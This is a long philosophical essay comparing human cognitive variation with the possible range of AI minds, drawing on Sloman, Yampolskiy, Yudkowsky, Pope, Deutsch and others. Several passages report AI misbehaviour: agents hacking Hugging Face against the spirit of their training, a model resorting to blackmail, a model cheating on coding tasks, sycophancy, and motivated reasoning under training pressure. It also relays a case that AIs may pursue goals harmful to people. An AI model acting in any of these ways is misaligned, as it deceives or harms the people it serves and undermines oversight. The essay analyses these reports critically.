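# What the variety of human minds says about the range of possible minds

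## What human variation could tell us about other minds

People differ in how they perceive, remember and reason, but all human brains share the same general plan and evolutionary history. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what those differences reveal about minds in general and artificial minds in particular. Some take the variety among people as a clue to how varied minds can be, while others think people are so alike that their differences reveal almost nothing about the range of possible minds.

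*It's as Simple as One, Two, Three* (Feynman and Leighton, 1988) recounts how the physicist Richard Feynman, as a graduate student at Princeton, found that he could count silently to 60 at a steady rate, in about 48 seconds. He could read while he counted, and could even tally the lines of a newspaper article, but he could not talk. John Tukey, later a famous statistician, heard this over breakfast and bet that he himself could talk while counting and that Feynman could not read. Feynman then read from a book while counting, Tukey recited "Mary had a little lamb" while counting, and both finished on time. Feynman had been counting by talking to himself, so he could not speak aloud, while Tukey had been watching an imagined tape with numbers on it, so he could not read. This is an anecdote about two people, told decades later, but it does not depend on either man's report of his own thoughts,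 because we can infer each man's method from what he could not do while counting.

Feynman and Tukey count differently, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, differs from both men in ways that they do not differ from each other. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, describes these differences with the chatbots of early 2024 in mind. Such a model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, with a separate computation for each. An operator can halt the model between two tokens, use the computers for something else and resume a week later without affecting the output. One model can run as many instances at once, none of which has access to the others' conversations. Anyone with the transcript of a conversation can copy it, edit it, merge it with another or give it to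 a different model to continue. Nobody can do any of this to a person. Shanahan points out that if a child's brain stopped halfway through catching a ball, the ball would keep moving.

### The space of possible minds

The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman (1984) proposed a framework for such comparisons in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He wanted researchers to stop looking for one line between things with minds and things without, and to study the similarities and differences among many kinds of system. He started from a list of differences: between one adult and another, adults and infants, different cultures, humans and chimpanzees or mice, all of these and machines, and identical computers running different programs. He listed the differences among people alongside those between people and machines, and in the passages that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book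 of Minds*, he does not rank them by size.

Sloman expected the space of possible minds to be highly structured. He wrote that it "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". In his view, systems fall into many groups with gaps between them, and there are "not two but many extremes", with thermostats and engine governors near one of them.

Yampolskiy (2014) summarises Sloman's two-part programme in *The Universe of Minds*. Researchers would survey what different minds can do, including things that happen only inside them, such as recognising a face. They would then work out which mechanisms explain those abilities. The two men at the Princeton breakfast did this on a small scale when they compared what each could do while counting and inferred from that how each of them counted. In a later text, Sloman added a second space to the space of designs, called niche space, in which each point is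 a set of requirements that a design might have to meet. Many architectures can succeed, in different ways and in different niches, so the variety of minds that exist depends on the requirements they face as well as on which designs could work.

"Mind space" now usually means the set of all possible minds, pictured as points that are farther apart the more the minds differ. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in it the animals of this planet, extraterrestrial intelligence, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every form of AI that people might create. Humans occupy some region of this space, but its size is hard to say because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two minds.

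Counting minds does not get round the difficulty, because a set of minds can be infinite and still contain very little variety. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who treats minds as programs, has a short proof that there are infinitely many. He starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, changes the copy's favourite number to N+1, and repeats this without end. He assumes that a single unique fact is enough to tell two minds apart, so every mind in the series counts as new, even though they differ only in their favourite number.

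### Floor, sample or no guide

The most cautious use of human variation is as a minimum. Take the two people who differ most, on whatever scale one prefers. Both are possible minds, so the greatest difference between any two possible minds must be at least as large as the difference between them. This is close to arithmetic: adding members to a set cannot bring its two most distant members closer together. (It can reduce the average distance, so the guarantee covers the extremes only.)

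Applying the minimum to AI also requires assuming that a program could do what a human brain does. Yampolskiy argues that anyone who accepts materialism must also accept that accurate software simulations of human minds are possible. If they are, the set of possible programs includes counterparts of Feynman and Tukey. "Must" is too strong, since a materialist can hold that a mind depends on living tissue. The assumption is easier to accept for abilities and behaviour than for consciousness.

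A bolder reading treats humanity as a representative sample of possible minds, one whose variety reflects that of the whole population. A pollster who questions a thousand randomly chosen voters can estimate how divided the country is. If human minds were a random sample of possible minds, the differences among people would similarly give an estimate of the total variety, as well as a minimum. But human minds all come from one lineage, and how badly this biases the sample is disputed.

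Human variation might also be no guide at all to other minds. It would still set a lower bound on the range of possible minds, but the true range could be so much wider that the bound is useless for prediction. Or people might not vary in the ways that other minds do. A large enough study could chart how people differ in the imagery they count with, as Feynman and Tukey did, but no study of people could show the effects of running as a thousand simultaneous instances, because no person does so.

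The existence of human minds shows that the range of possible minds is at least as wide as the human range. This is not evidence for the separate claim that the AI minds people actually make will stay inside the human range or close to it. Those AI minds could fall in the middle of the human range or far outside it, and human minds would be among the possible minds either way.

Even if humanity were a perfect sample of P, that would not settle the question about L, because AI developers do not pick designs from P at random. An argument for the ceiling has to be based on the data developers use, the training methods that work, what customers will pay for and what the hardware allows.

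### Conceivable, buildable and likely minds

In everyday speech, a "possible" mind can be one that involves no contradiction (conceivable), one that someone could make with real resources (buildable), or one that people will probably make soon (likely). These sets differ greatly in size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, meant conceivable minds when he wrote in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) that mind space contains at least one mind with almost any logically consistent property a reader might imagine.

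An example from Yampolskiy shows how much conceivable minds can differ from likely ones. A mind with infinite computing power could find the best solution to any problem by trying every possibility. Such a mind is conceivable because its description contains no contradiction, but no likely mind could work this way. Physical limits on computation rule out exhaustive search for most real problems, so any mind that people make will have to rely on shortcuts that give good enough answers.

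Unlike the mind in that example, some minds could be built but are still very unlikely. Yampolskiy imagines a series of minds with a built-in delay after every step of computation, one nanosecond in the first mind, two in the second, and so on. A programmer could already add a delay of an hour per step to an existing AI system. Yampolskiy would count the result as a new design, but hardly anyone would have a reason to run it.

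Disputes about AI often confuse conceivable minds with likely ones. One person claims that an artificial mind could want anything, and another replies that no company would train a system to want such things. Both can be right, because the first is talking about conceivable minds and the second about likely ones. The set of likely minds also changes as methods improve and costs fall, while the set of conceivable minds stays the same.

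### One brain plan, and how a language model is made

All humans share one brain plan, meaning that their brains have the same major parts in roughly the same places, use the same kinds of cell, and grow under the direction of largely the same genes. Yudkowsky calls humans a natural class because they share this architecture, and he denies that AIs form such a class. Much of the wiring between brain cells, however, depends on what happens to a person. Yampolskiy notes that identical twins start from the same blueprint and still have distinct minds. The capacity of one brain plan to develop differently under different experience or injury is called plasticity, and it is one reason Feynman and Tukey could have the same kind of brain and count in different ways. How to reconcile cognitive diversity with the assumption of a single human nature is an old philosophical problem, and *Human Cognitive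 Diversity* (2024) includes a recent treatment of it.

A language model, by contrast, begins as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which mostly start at random values. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. At each point in a passage, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can plausibly continue almost any kind of text, from a legal contract to a quarrel in an online forum.

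Developers then train the network further, commonly by showing it examples of good answers and adjusting it towards responses that people rate highly. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes the pretrained model as a statistical imitator of any region of its training text, with everything else added on top. He thinks models have become sycophantic because companies select them by their popularity with users. His post is a short personal sketch, and laboratories differ in their training methods, but the order of the stages is standard.

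A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so each new conversation starts from the same weights. Within a conversation, the model adopts a persona, a character with recognisable traits. The default persona is something like a helpful assistant, but the model can adopt many others if a user asks.

In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy stresses that developers train language models to imitate people and what people have put on the internet, and that evolution plays no part in this. There is reason to expect models to resemble people, because the text comes from people, but also to differ from them, because the process is different. Karpathy gives weight to both reasons. He describes animal intelligence, including that of humans, as a single point or a little cloud in a large space, and he regards language models as the first non-animal intelligence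 humanity has met, though one still rooted in human artifacts.

### Three views

On the small-cluster view, humans are nearly identical compared with the variety possible for AI. On the near-human view, the AI minds people actually build will fall within or close to the human range. On the minimum-only view, human variation proves that minds can vary at least as much as humans do, but gives little indication of how much more they could vary.

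The small-cluster view and the near-human view are compatible, because the first is about possible minds and the second is about likely ones. Humans may occupy a tiny part of mind space, and the AI systems of the coming years may occupy another tiny part right beside it. The minimum-only view is also compatible with a small human cluster, but anyone who holds both has to learn the size of the rest of mind space from something other than the differences among people.

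## The view that all humans form one small cluster

The best-known statement of the small-cluster view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the design space of minds. He calls "What will artificial intelligences be like?" a trick question because AIs, unlike humans, need not share a common nature. He compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, a group too varied for anyone to say much about what its members do. Yudkowsky (2002) had drawn a similar contrast between "minds-in-general" and the intelligences that evolution has produced so far, and argued that minds-in-general could have several fundamental advantages.

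### The dot and the regions around it

Yudkowsky pictures mind space as a set of nested regions. All humans fit into a tiny dot because, he writes, members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. A region around the dot holds transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than ours but would still be people in a sense we would recognise. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the space holds minds in general, including possible AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. In another version, which Yampolskiy quotes, all biological life fits into a tiny circle around the human one, so a beetle's mind would be closer to ours than most possible minds are.

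The sphere of minds sits inside a larger space of optimisation processes, which search among possibilities and favour some over others. Natural selection, for example, produces eyes and wings without having a mind. The boundary between minds and other optimisation processes is less clear. Yudkowsky suggests that AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with infinite computing power, may fall outside the sphere. One reader complained in the comments that the essay offers no usable definition of a mind, because a human brain counts as one, evolution does not, and AIXI may or may not. The complaint matters because the more kinds of process we call minds, the smaller the human dot looks. Yudkowsky is wary of people who defend a claim about all minds by saying that any counterexample isn't a mind. His map is an illustration, and he doesn't measure how far apart its regions are.

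Yudkowsky draws only a modest conclusion from this picture, that readers should stop generalising about all minds, whether they claim that every mind does something or that none does. He thinks people reach such conclusions by imagining themselves in the mind's place. Someone who would refuse to spend eternity on a pointless task may decide that no AI could do it either, as if something sensible inside the machine could read its program and reject it. Yudkowsky would rather start from how a particular mind is built and work out what that construction causes. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the mistake as imagining AIs as a weird tribe across the river and asking about the tribe's customs, when the answer to most such questions depends on the AI.

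### The trillion-bit argument

Yudkowsky supports this moral by considering how many minds someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, about the size of a language model with 60 billion weights at 16 bits each. There are two to the trillionth power strings of exactly that length, a number with about 300 billion digits. Yudkowsky writes that a claim about every mind in the set has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. Arbital has a smaller version of the argument, in which a billion yes-or-no design choices give at least two to the billionth power designs.

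The argument is persuasive because it resembles reasoning about repeated trials, but specifications of minds are not independent trials. If each of N minds had an independent chance ε of breaking a rule, the chance that all of them kept it would be (1 − ε)^N. If N is two to the trillionth power, this is practically zero even when ε is one in a trillion trillion. But a single fact can make a rule hold for every mind, and if the rule follows from logic or mathematics, ε is zero and no number of minds will produce an exception.

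A commenter on the essay gave an example of a claim that holds for every mind in the trillion-bit set, although it has two to the trillionth power chances to fail. Mathematicians have proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no mind in the set can do this. The commenter admitted that this is true of everything, rocks included, so it isn't specific to minds. The commenter's second proposal, that any input changes a mind's state, is closer to a definition of a mind than a discovery about minds. Yampolskiy's point that minds with limited computing power need shortcuts for most real problems is more informative, and it covers every mind that anyone could build. Yudkowsky leaves some room for such truths, since he claims only that almost any *logically consistent* property belongs to some mind.

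The same commenter noticed that the count works best for properties that depend on a single bit. Half of all strings of a given length have a 1 in the seventeenth place, so the claim that they all do is false. Honesty or curiosity would depend on many bits together, and we can't tell from the number of strings how often such a property occurs.

The count also includes many strings that add no variety. Many describe no mind at all. Yampolskiy grants that not every number encodes a mind, and he cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. He suggests a time limit on the check, which would make it feasible but could miss slow minds. Other strings describe the same mind. If a mind needs only a billion bits, the remaining 999 billion can hold data that the program never reads. Those bits can be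 filled in two to the power of 999 billion ways, all of which give a mind that behaves in exactly the same way.

The number of possible humans is also enormous. If people could differ at just a million places in the genome, with two options at each, there would be two to the millionth power possible genomes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky would still put all the resulting people in the human dot. So a large number of possible designs does not by itself mean that minds vary widely.

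I think the argument still shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who says that all minds must do something needs a reason that covers every case, and having seen it in every human is not enough. Arbital allows that we can think about what *most* designs are like, though we would need some way to weigh one region of mind space against another. The entry adds that if most designs have a property we dislike, we may still be able to find one that lacks it.

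### People, petunias and building blocks

Yudkowsky's essay opens with ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that cells use to make ATP, the molecule that supplies much of their energy. The machine is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and Yudkowsky says it has not changed significantly in two billion years. Evolution conserves a gene once many other genes depend on it, because a mutation in it tends to break them all. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, since they need not have anything of this kind in common.

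Phil Goetz, one of the commenters, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but called this argument invalid. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life on Earth is like a set of Lego, in which the same bricks can make very different things. He then parodied the argument by applying it to world literature. The word "the" is identical in English poems, novels and legal documents, and has hardly changed since the seventeenth century, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning two works of literature from different countries might be less similar than *Hamlet* is to a restaurant menu.

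Some answers missed the point, such as the remark that some languages have no "the". One reader asked why two works from different cultures couldn't differ as much as *Hamlet* and a menu do, and someone replied that they could but usually don't. A better answer drew on evolution, which locks a working part into place when other parts come to rely on it. The reader who gave this answer took Yudkowsky to mean that AI designers face no such constraint. On this reading, the example explains why living things form a natural class and AI designs do not.

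That answer defends the example but leaves the comparison with the petunia unsupported. Common descent explains why you and the petunia share parts, but it isn't evidence of how alike two AI designs will be. AI developers also reuse parts. Nearly all of today's large language models are built around the transformer, a type of neural network. By Goetz's reasoning, though, sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee that these models think alike, just as sharing ATP synthase doesn't make a person think like a petunia.

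Another commenter objected that the comparison is about genes, whereas minds come largely from experience. This person wrote that a clone of Einstein raised among wolves would have a smart wolf's mind in a human body, and expected the first general AI systems to fall near the human region for similar reasons. Someone replied that a cloned wolf raised by Einsteins would not become an Einstein, because it lacks the necessary brain. The two thought experiments are compatible, since a mind can need both a suitable design and a suitable upbringing. Language models make the question harder, because they combine a very unfamiliar design with training on human text.

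### Humans as a share of all programs

Yampolskiy reaches a similar view by treating minds as software. He describes a mind as a program that shows intelligence once it has a body or virtual environment to act in. Programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and each string is also a whole number in binary notation, so one could in principle list all minds in numerical order, and the list would be infinite. He compares this list with the roughly 7 billion people alive when he wrote, in 2014, and the roughly 100 billion who had ever lived. He considers human minds very homogeneous in both brain design and knowledge, and their differences trivial compared with the full range of possible minds.

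Yampolskiy's proof that the list of possible minds is infinite does not establish that all humans form one small cluster. Any finite set makes up a vanishing share of an infinite list, so the fraction of entries that belong to actual humans approaches zero as the list goes on. Yampolskiy says the same of dog minds and bug minds, and it would also be true of all the AI systems that people will ever run, however strange or varied.

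An infinite list can also lack variety, as his favourite-number series shows. The claim that human minds are all similar is a separate one that needs evidence about humans.

Yampolskiy also argues that no human could ever fully understand some of the minds on the list, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This is one real difference from human minds, although a mind could have more states simply by having a bigger memory.

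He also thinks that the minds human engineers have designed occupy only a tiny region of the map. He still finds an "incredible richness and diversity of designs" within that region, from simulations of individual neurons to systems that manipulate symbols.

### From possible minds to the systems people build

The counting arguments are about conceivable minds, so we can't use them to predict which minds people will build. Readers of the online forum LessWrong raised this in 2012, in the discussion under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*. A commenter called stcredzero wrote that the set of AIs a few tens of thousands of researchers could produce in the near term is finite, though its members might still span a large region. Another commenter, wedrifid, argued that the odds of a particular kind of mind coming into existence have almost nothing to do with its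 share of mind space, because someone has to choose it or make a small error while aiming at something else. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has likewise replied to Yudkowsky that the minds people make come from a much narrower range than the map suggests.

So anyone who thinks that current systems lie far from the human dot has to argue from how developers make them. Yudkowsky also does this. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book uses an analogy with human evolution. In the analogy, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet many of those descendants use contraception. Training might similarly reward one thing and leave an AI pursuing another. Soares fears AIs that don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, killing us as a side effect.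 This argument depends on training being an unreliable way to instil goals, not on mind space being large. Its main example is our own species, so it could apply even to an AI that was quite human in other respects.

In November 2025, Karpathy compared the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Animals must keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, and natural selection has given them fear, anger, disgust, and drives for status and reproduction. Social life also makes them devote a great deal of brainpower to allies and rivals. Language models are instead under pressure to imitate text and please users, and reinforcement learning gives them an incentive to guess what task they are facing.

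Karpathy expects models to have more uneven abilities than animals as a result. An animal can die from failing at any task, so animals need general competence, while a model can stay in use even if it fails at something as easy as counting the letters in a word. He considers these pressures more important than the difference between brain tissue and computer chips, because they determine how each kind of mind develops.

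Karpathy's lists are a reason to expect differences, but they don't measure how large the differences are. Different pressures can also lead to similar results, as with the wings of birds and bats. Imitating human text should make models more like us, as Karpathy grants. His "little cloud" also includes all animals, so it is much bigger than Yudkowsky's dot.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He describes AI as grown more than designed, because developers repeat a simple optimisation step using enormous computing power. The resulting system works with abstract concepts and can simulate facets of human behaviour. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in brains, without understanding the whole. He says its intelligence is not directly comparable to ours, and that it can become very useful or very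 dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, without matching them at everything. He thinks we can't assume that it follows human principles by default, or that it extends them to new situations as a person would, because it comes from a fundamentally different process.

This warning is about what developers are entitled to assume, and it would be reasonable even if the systems turned out to be close to us. Pachocki's examples don't show how close they are. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. A human hacker might make the same distinction. Pachocki also warns that a model with generally well-intentioned thoughts can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend those thoughts to suit the goal. He calls this reasoning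 in a motivated way, which psychologists have long studied in people.

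## The view that AI minds will fall within or near the human range

The near-human view has two main defences, which share almost no premises. Quintin Pope argues from how developers train AI systems. The physicist David Deutsch argues from what computers can do in principle, so his conclusion would cover any general intelligence.

### Pope's argument from training

In a podcast early in 2023, Yudkowsky described mind space again, this time as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) called this image extremely misleading because real data with many dimensions almost never fill a sphere.

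Photographs illustrate Pope's idea. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 numbers to describe, so it is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like static. The recognisable photographs lie on thin, curved surfaces, which mathematicians call manifolds, with vast gaps between them. The number of independent ways the photographs vary, called their intrinsic dimension, is far below 10,000. Pope expects the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to lie on thin surfaces too, forming a sparse hairball rather than the ball that Yudkowsky pictures.

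Pope also thinks that very few learning processes can produce a powerful mind. He lists eleven alternatives that researchers had tried, including networks that edit their own weights, architectures bred by simulated evolution, and learning rules modelled on biological neurons. Most worked poorly. The best results came from a lot of self-supervised prediction, such as pretraining on text, plus a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. He thinks the human brain learns in much the same way. He doesn't think this is a coincidence, since most of the researchers were looking for whatever worked on language and weren't interested in copying the brain.

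He argues that within that family of methods, data shape a mind more than architecture does. Researchers developed the transformer for language, but with almost no changes it can also learn to recognise images, process audio and play games. Brains are flexible too. When a person loses a sense, the brain regions that served it take on other work. The training data are mostly human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. A system that learns roughly as a brain does, and learns from human writing, should therefore be more like a person than the size of mind space suggests.

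If experience shapes minds this strongly, people with very different lives should also have quite different minds. Pope expects humans to be spread widely among the minds that people are likely to build, since those minds will also draw on human experience, through human data.

His geometry supports the view less than it seems to, because the number of ways in which minds vary doesn't determine how much they vary. A thread has only one dimension but can be any length. One commenter added that Yudkowsky's picture would still hold if minds varied in 40 ways and humans in only three of them. The likeness between brains and AI is some evidence for the view, but it would be stronger evidence if the two had arrived at the same method independently. The inventors of artificial neural networks and reinforcement learning took some of their ideas from neurons and animal learning.

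So the argument depends mostly on the data. Language models learn from human writing, but a child spends years learning from sights, sounds, touch and the results of her own movements before she can read. People produce text only once they already have minds. If data matter as much as Pope says, this difference should matter too. Pope acknowledged in the comments that there are still huge gaps between what a language model learns from and what a brain learns from, and he found it rather surprising that models had come as close as they had.

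### Stitched networks and forty parameters

Pope cited two studies as evidence that similar training leaves little room for networks to differ internally. One of them, *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022), addresses the mismatch between the internal codes of separately trained networks. If you train one network design several times on the same images of handwritten digits, each trained network will have a different internal code for the same image. But the networks' codes often differ by little more than a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale, so the angles between the codes for different images stay about the same from one network to the next.

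The researchers therefore chose a set of reference items, called anchors, and described every other item by its similarity to each anchor. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two items' codes. With 300 anchors, each item is described by a list of 300 similarities. Rotating or rescaling the whole set of codes doesn't change that list.

This let the researchers stitch two networks together by joining the part of one that encodes the input to the part of the other that gives the answer. Neither part needed further training after the join, though the answering part had to learn beforehand to work with similarities.

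Stitching worked far better with similarities than with the raw codes, but accuracy often dropped a lot. On one text classification test, networks that used similarities scored 88 out of 100 unstitched and 76 when stitched across different pretrained models, while stitching with raw codes gave 21. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one classifier scored 73 with the encoder it had trained on and 37 when a transformer replaced that encoder. Some pairs of image models did much better on an easier task.

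Another experiment by Moschella and colleagues comes closer to supporting Pope's argument. They trained about 2,000 networks on a single classification task, varying the number of layers, the training procedure and the random starting point. The more accurate networks tended to have codes more like those of a reference network that did the task well. Success at a task seems to limit how a network can represent it, at least when all the networks learn from the same data.

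*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives the method a chapter and treats it as the foundation for several related techniques. The chapter also states the method's main requirement, which is knowing which items in one set of codes correspond to which items in the other.

Pope described the other study as training an ImageNet classifier through only 40 parameters out of nearly 30 million. He cited a later version of a paper by Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*. In the 2021 version, the largest network, with 28.5 million weights, used 40 variables to learn CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. A different network needed 120 variables to learn ImageNet. Even so, the large network did slightly better with 40 variables than with all its weights free to change, getting 70.2% of the test images right rather than 68.9%.

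But Li and colleagues had to train the whole network before they could find the 40 variables. They saved its weights after each pass through the data and worked out the 40 directions in which the weights had moved most. Then they went back to the starting weights and trained again, changing them only along those directions. An earlier team, which chose its directions at random, needed nearly 8,000 of them to reach 58% accuracy with a much smaller network, compared with 84% for ordinary training.

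The number 40 therefore describes the route one network took from one starting point. A network with another starting point would probably need its own 40 directions, and the study doesn't measure how much the resulting networks differ. Pope granted that ordinary training is much less restrictive than this procedure, but he still expected the variety it produces to have a very low intrinsic dimension.

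Neither study compared a network with a person, and networks could all resemble one another and still be unlike us. The stitching results support the principle that similar training gives similar internal codes, but that principle applies to humans only to the extent that a brain's training resembles a network's. To find out whether large models arrive at human concepts, researchers have to include people in the comparison.

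### If training methods change

Pope's argument is about the near future, and it assumes that developers will keep using mostly human data and relatively little reinforcement learning. Both assumptions could fail. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a test gets the same reward whether it solves the problem as a programmer would or in a way no person has tried. Human text shapes the model's initial behavior, but the more its training depends on such rewards, the less that text determines how it eventually behaves. In an extreme case, some Go programs have surpassed every human player by playing against themselves, without studying any human games.

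Pope answered the worry about new methods by saying that, in his experience, successful advances had fitted in with existing techniques, and he expected this to continue. Yet the last item on his own list of alternatives combined reinforcement learning with having a model rewrite its future training data. He noted that this described Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and was arguably the state of the art in 2023. When a model writes part of its own training data, humans still influence it, but less directly. Pope's argument includes no estimate of how far this could move a model from the human range.

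### Human kinds of misbehaviour

Whereas Pope's studies looked inside networks, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) use the behaviour of AI systems as evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose online appendix lists six kinds of incident as signs of "alien drives". These include a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person.

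They are right that humans do all of these things too. But almost anything said by a model trained on human text will have a human precedent, whatever is going on inside the model, so the precedents are weak evidence about its drives. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute, but their own reading could be similarly hard to refute unless they say in advance what would count as an alien act.

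They also discuss the strange behaviour that models show under jailbreaking prompts, which people write to get round a model's restrictions. They dismiss it as a guide to superintelligent AI because they see no reason to expect such systems to face inputs chosen to trip them up. That may be fair for a forecast of ordinary behaviour, but unusual inputs are especially relevant to how far a model's behaviour *can* depart from ours.

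Barnett and colleagues' more useful addition is that training a network resembles learning in a brain more than it resembles evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour, much as learning changes the connections in a brain. They therefore expect training to have fairly predictable results, just as a child brought up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very likely come to condemn it too.

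Pope had made a similar point about evolution in 2023. It weakens the argument that training must produce goals nobody foresaw, but developers could still reliably train a system to want something that no person wants, so a predictable mind need not be human-like. A human-like mind also might not be safe. One commenter on the essay wrote that a human who became superintelligent would also pose a high risk of disaster, because people's preferences only partly overlap.

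### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch bases the near-human view on the universal computer rather than on claims about training data. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, he gives the example of his washing machine. Fifty years ago, such a machine had custom circuits that could only run a washing machine. Now it has a general-purpose chip, because programming one is cheaper than designing special circuits. In a piece on the Oxford Martin School website, he says that a program on a general-purpose computer could emulate, in as much detail as we like, anything that the laws of physics require objects to do, including whatever brains do.

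Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that people could understand anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could. By AGI he means a machine that can create understanding as people do. He reasons that a brain can perform all the basic operations of a universal computer, so "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which people can remove by using the same technology as the AGI. He also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that thinkers create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. If this is the only way to create them, every thinking being must work in fundamentally the same way, and Deutsch would call them all people. On his view, an AGI could still differ from us in speed, memory and knowledge.

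Universality alone can't make two minds alike. A universal computer can run every program in Yudkowsky's trillion-bit set, including the most bizarre, so if brains are universal, one kind of machine can run an enormous variety of minds. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make intricate enough changes to its neurons, but apes still don't think like humans.

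Some people also doubt that human brains are universal in the sense Deutsch's argument requires. In the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, commenters objected that a brain has finite memory and can't be wiped and reloaded, so its wiring may put some ideas permanently out of reach. One commenter added that computing something is different from understanding it. Given an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still not understand the answer.

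Deutsch replies to such worries that we already understand the world with the help of tools, and he quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The commenter answers that the understanding would belong to the person and the tool together. Someone whose brain had slowly merged with extra hardware might come to understand anything, but could not explain it all to their former self. If this is right, Deutsch has shown at most that an AGI would match a suitably enhanced human, and enhanced humans may be well outside the range of people alive now.

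The rest of the argument depends on Popper's premise, and even if it is true, it leaves open much of what a mind might want or think. Swindlers rely on guessing and criticism as much as physicists do. Deutsch's own account of prehistory shows how different two universal minds can be. He believes that early humans had all our mental potential, but that their cultures suppressed innovation so thoroughly that these people were "monstrously inhuman in the actual content of their thoughts".

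Patel also asked Deutsch about living people. Patel said that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with brain damage, because the others lack only knowledge and culture. He compared them to an acquaintance who could learn Mandarin but will never want to enough to do it.

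Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that people differ in more than what they have learned. Deutsch replied that the correlation might have an unmeasured cause, such as adults responding to some feature of the children's appearance. The near-human view has a problem whichever of them is right. If two people have the same potential and one will never use it, their potential is a poor guide to what either will think or do, and the same is true of an AI.

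### Universality and goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted that a creative AGI would need no limits on its knowledge, but asked Deutsch why it should need no limits on its goals. Deutsch replied that a machine built in 1900 to find new sources of electricity could never have invented nuclear power if it had been unable to think about uranium, and nobody at the time could have known that uranium would matter. He thinks fixed values lead to the same kind of dead end. In his view, a creative system needs values to choose between competing lines of research, and it must be able to change them as it learns.

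This is a reason to think that an AGI could revise its goals, but not that the revised goals would be like ours, since a mind free to change its values could move away from human ones as easily as towards them. Deutsch expects most AGIs to be decent because of how they would be brought up. He wants people to raise them as members of an open society, with full rights, and he says that very few children raised in such societies become a serious danger. This part of his case relies on what a mind learns and from whom, which makes it much closer to Pope's.

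Deutsch also doesn't apply his argument to the AI systems built so far. In 2019 he wrote that every improvement in chess programs had come from narrowing what they consider, which he regards as the opposite of what an AGI needs. When he spoke with Pinker, he was glad to have ChatGPT but saw no sign of AGI. So even if he is right about universal explainers, we can't infer from his argument how close today's language models are to us.

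## The view that human variation shows a minimum and nothing more

Pope and Deutsch both needed premises about training or computation to draw conclusions about artificial minds from human ones. On the minimum-only view, any such argument needs extra premises, because the differences among people by themselves show only that minds can vary at least as much as people do.

### From existence to a minimum

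Every human mind exists, and whatever exists is possible, so the set of possible minds contains every human mind. On any fixed scale, the greatest distance between two possible minds is therefore at least as large as the greatest distance between two human minds.

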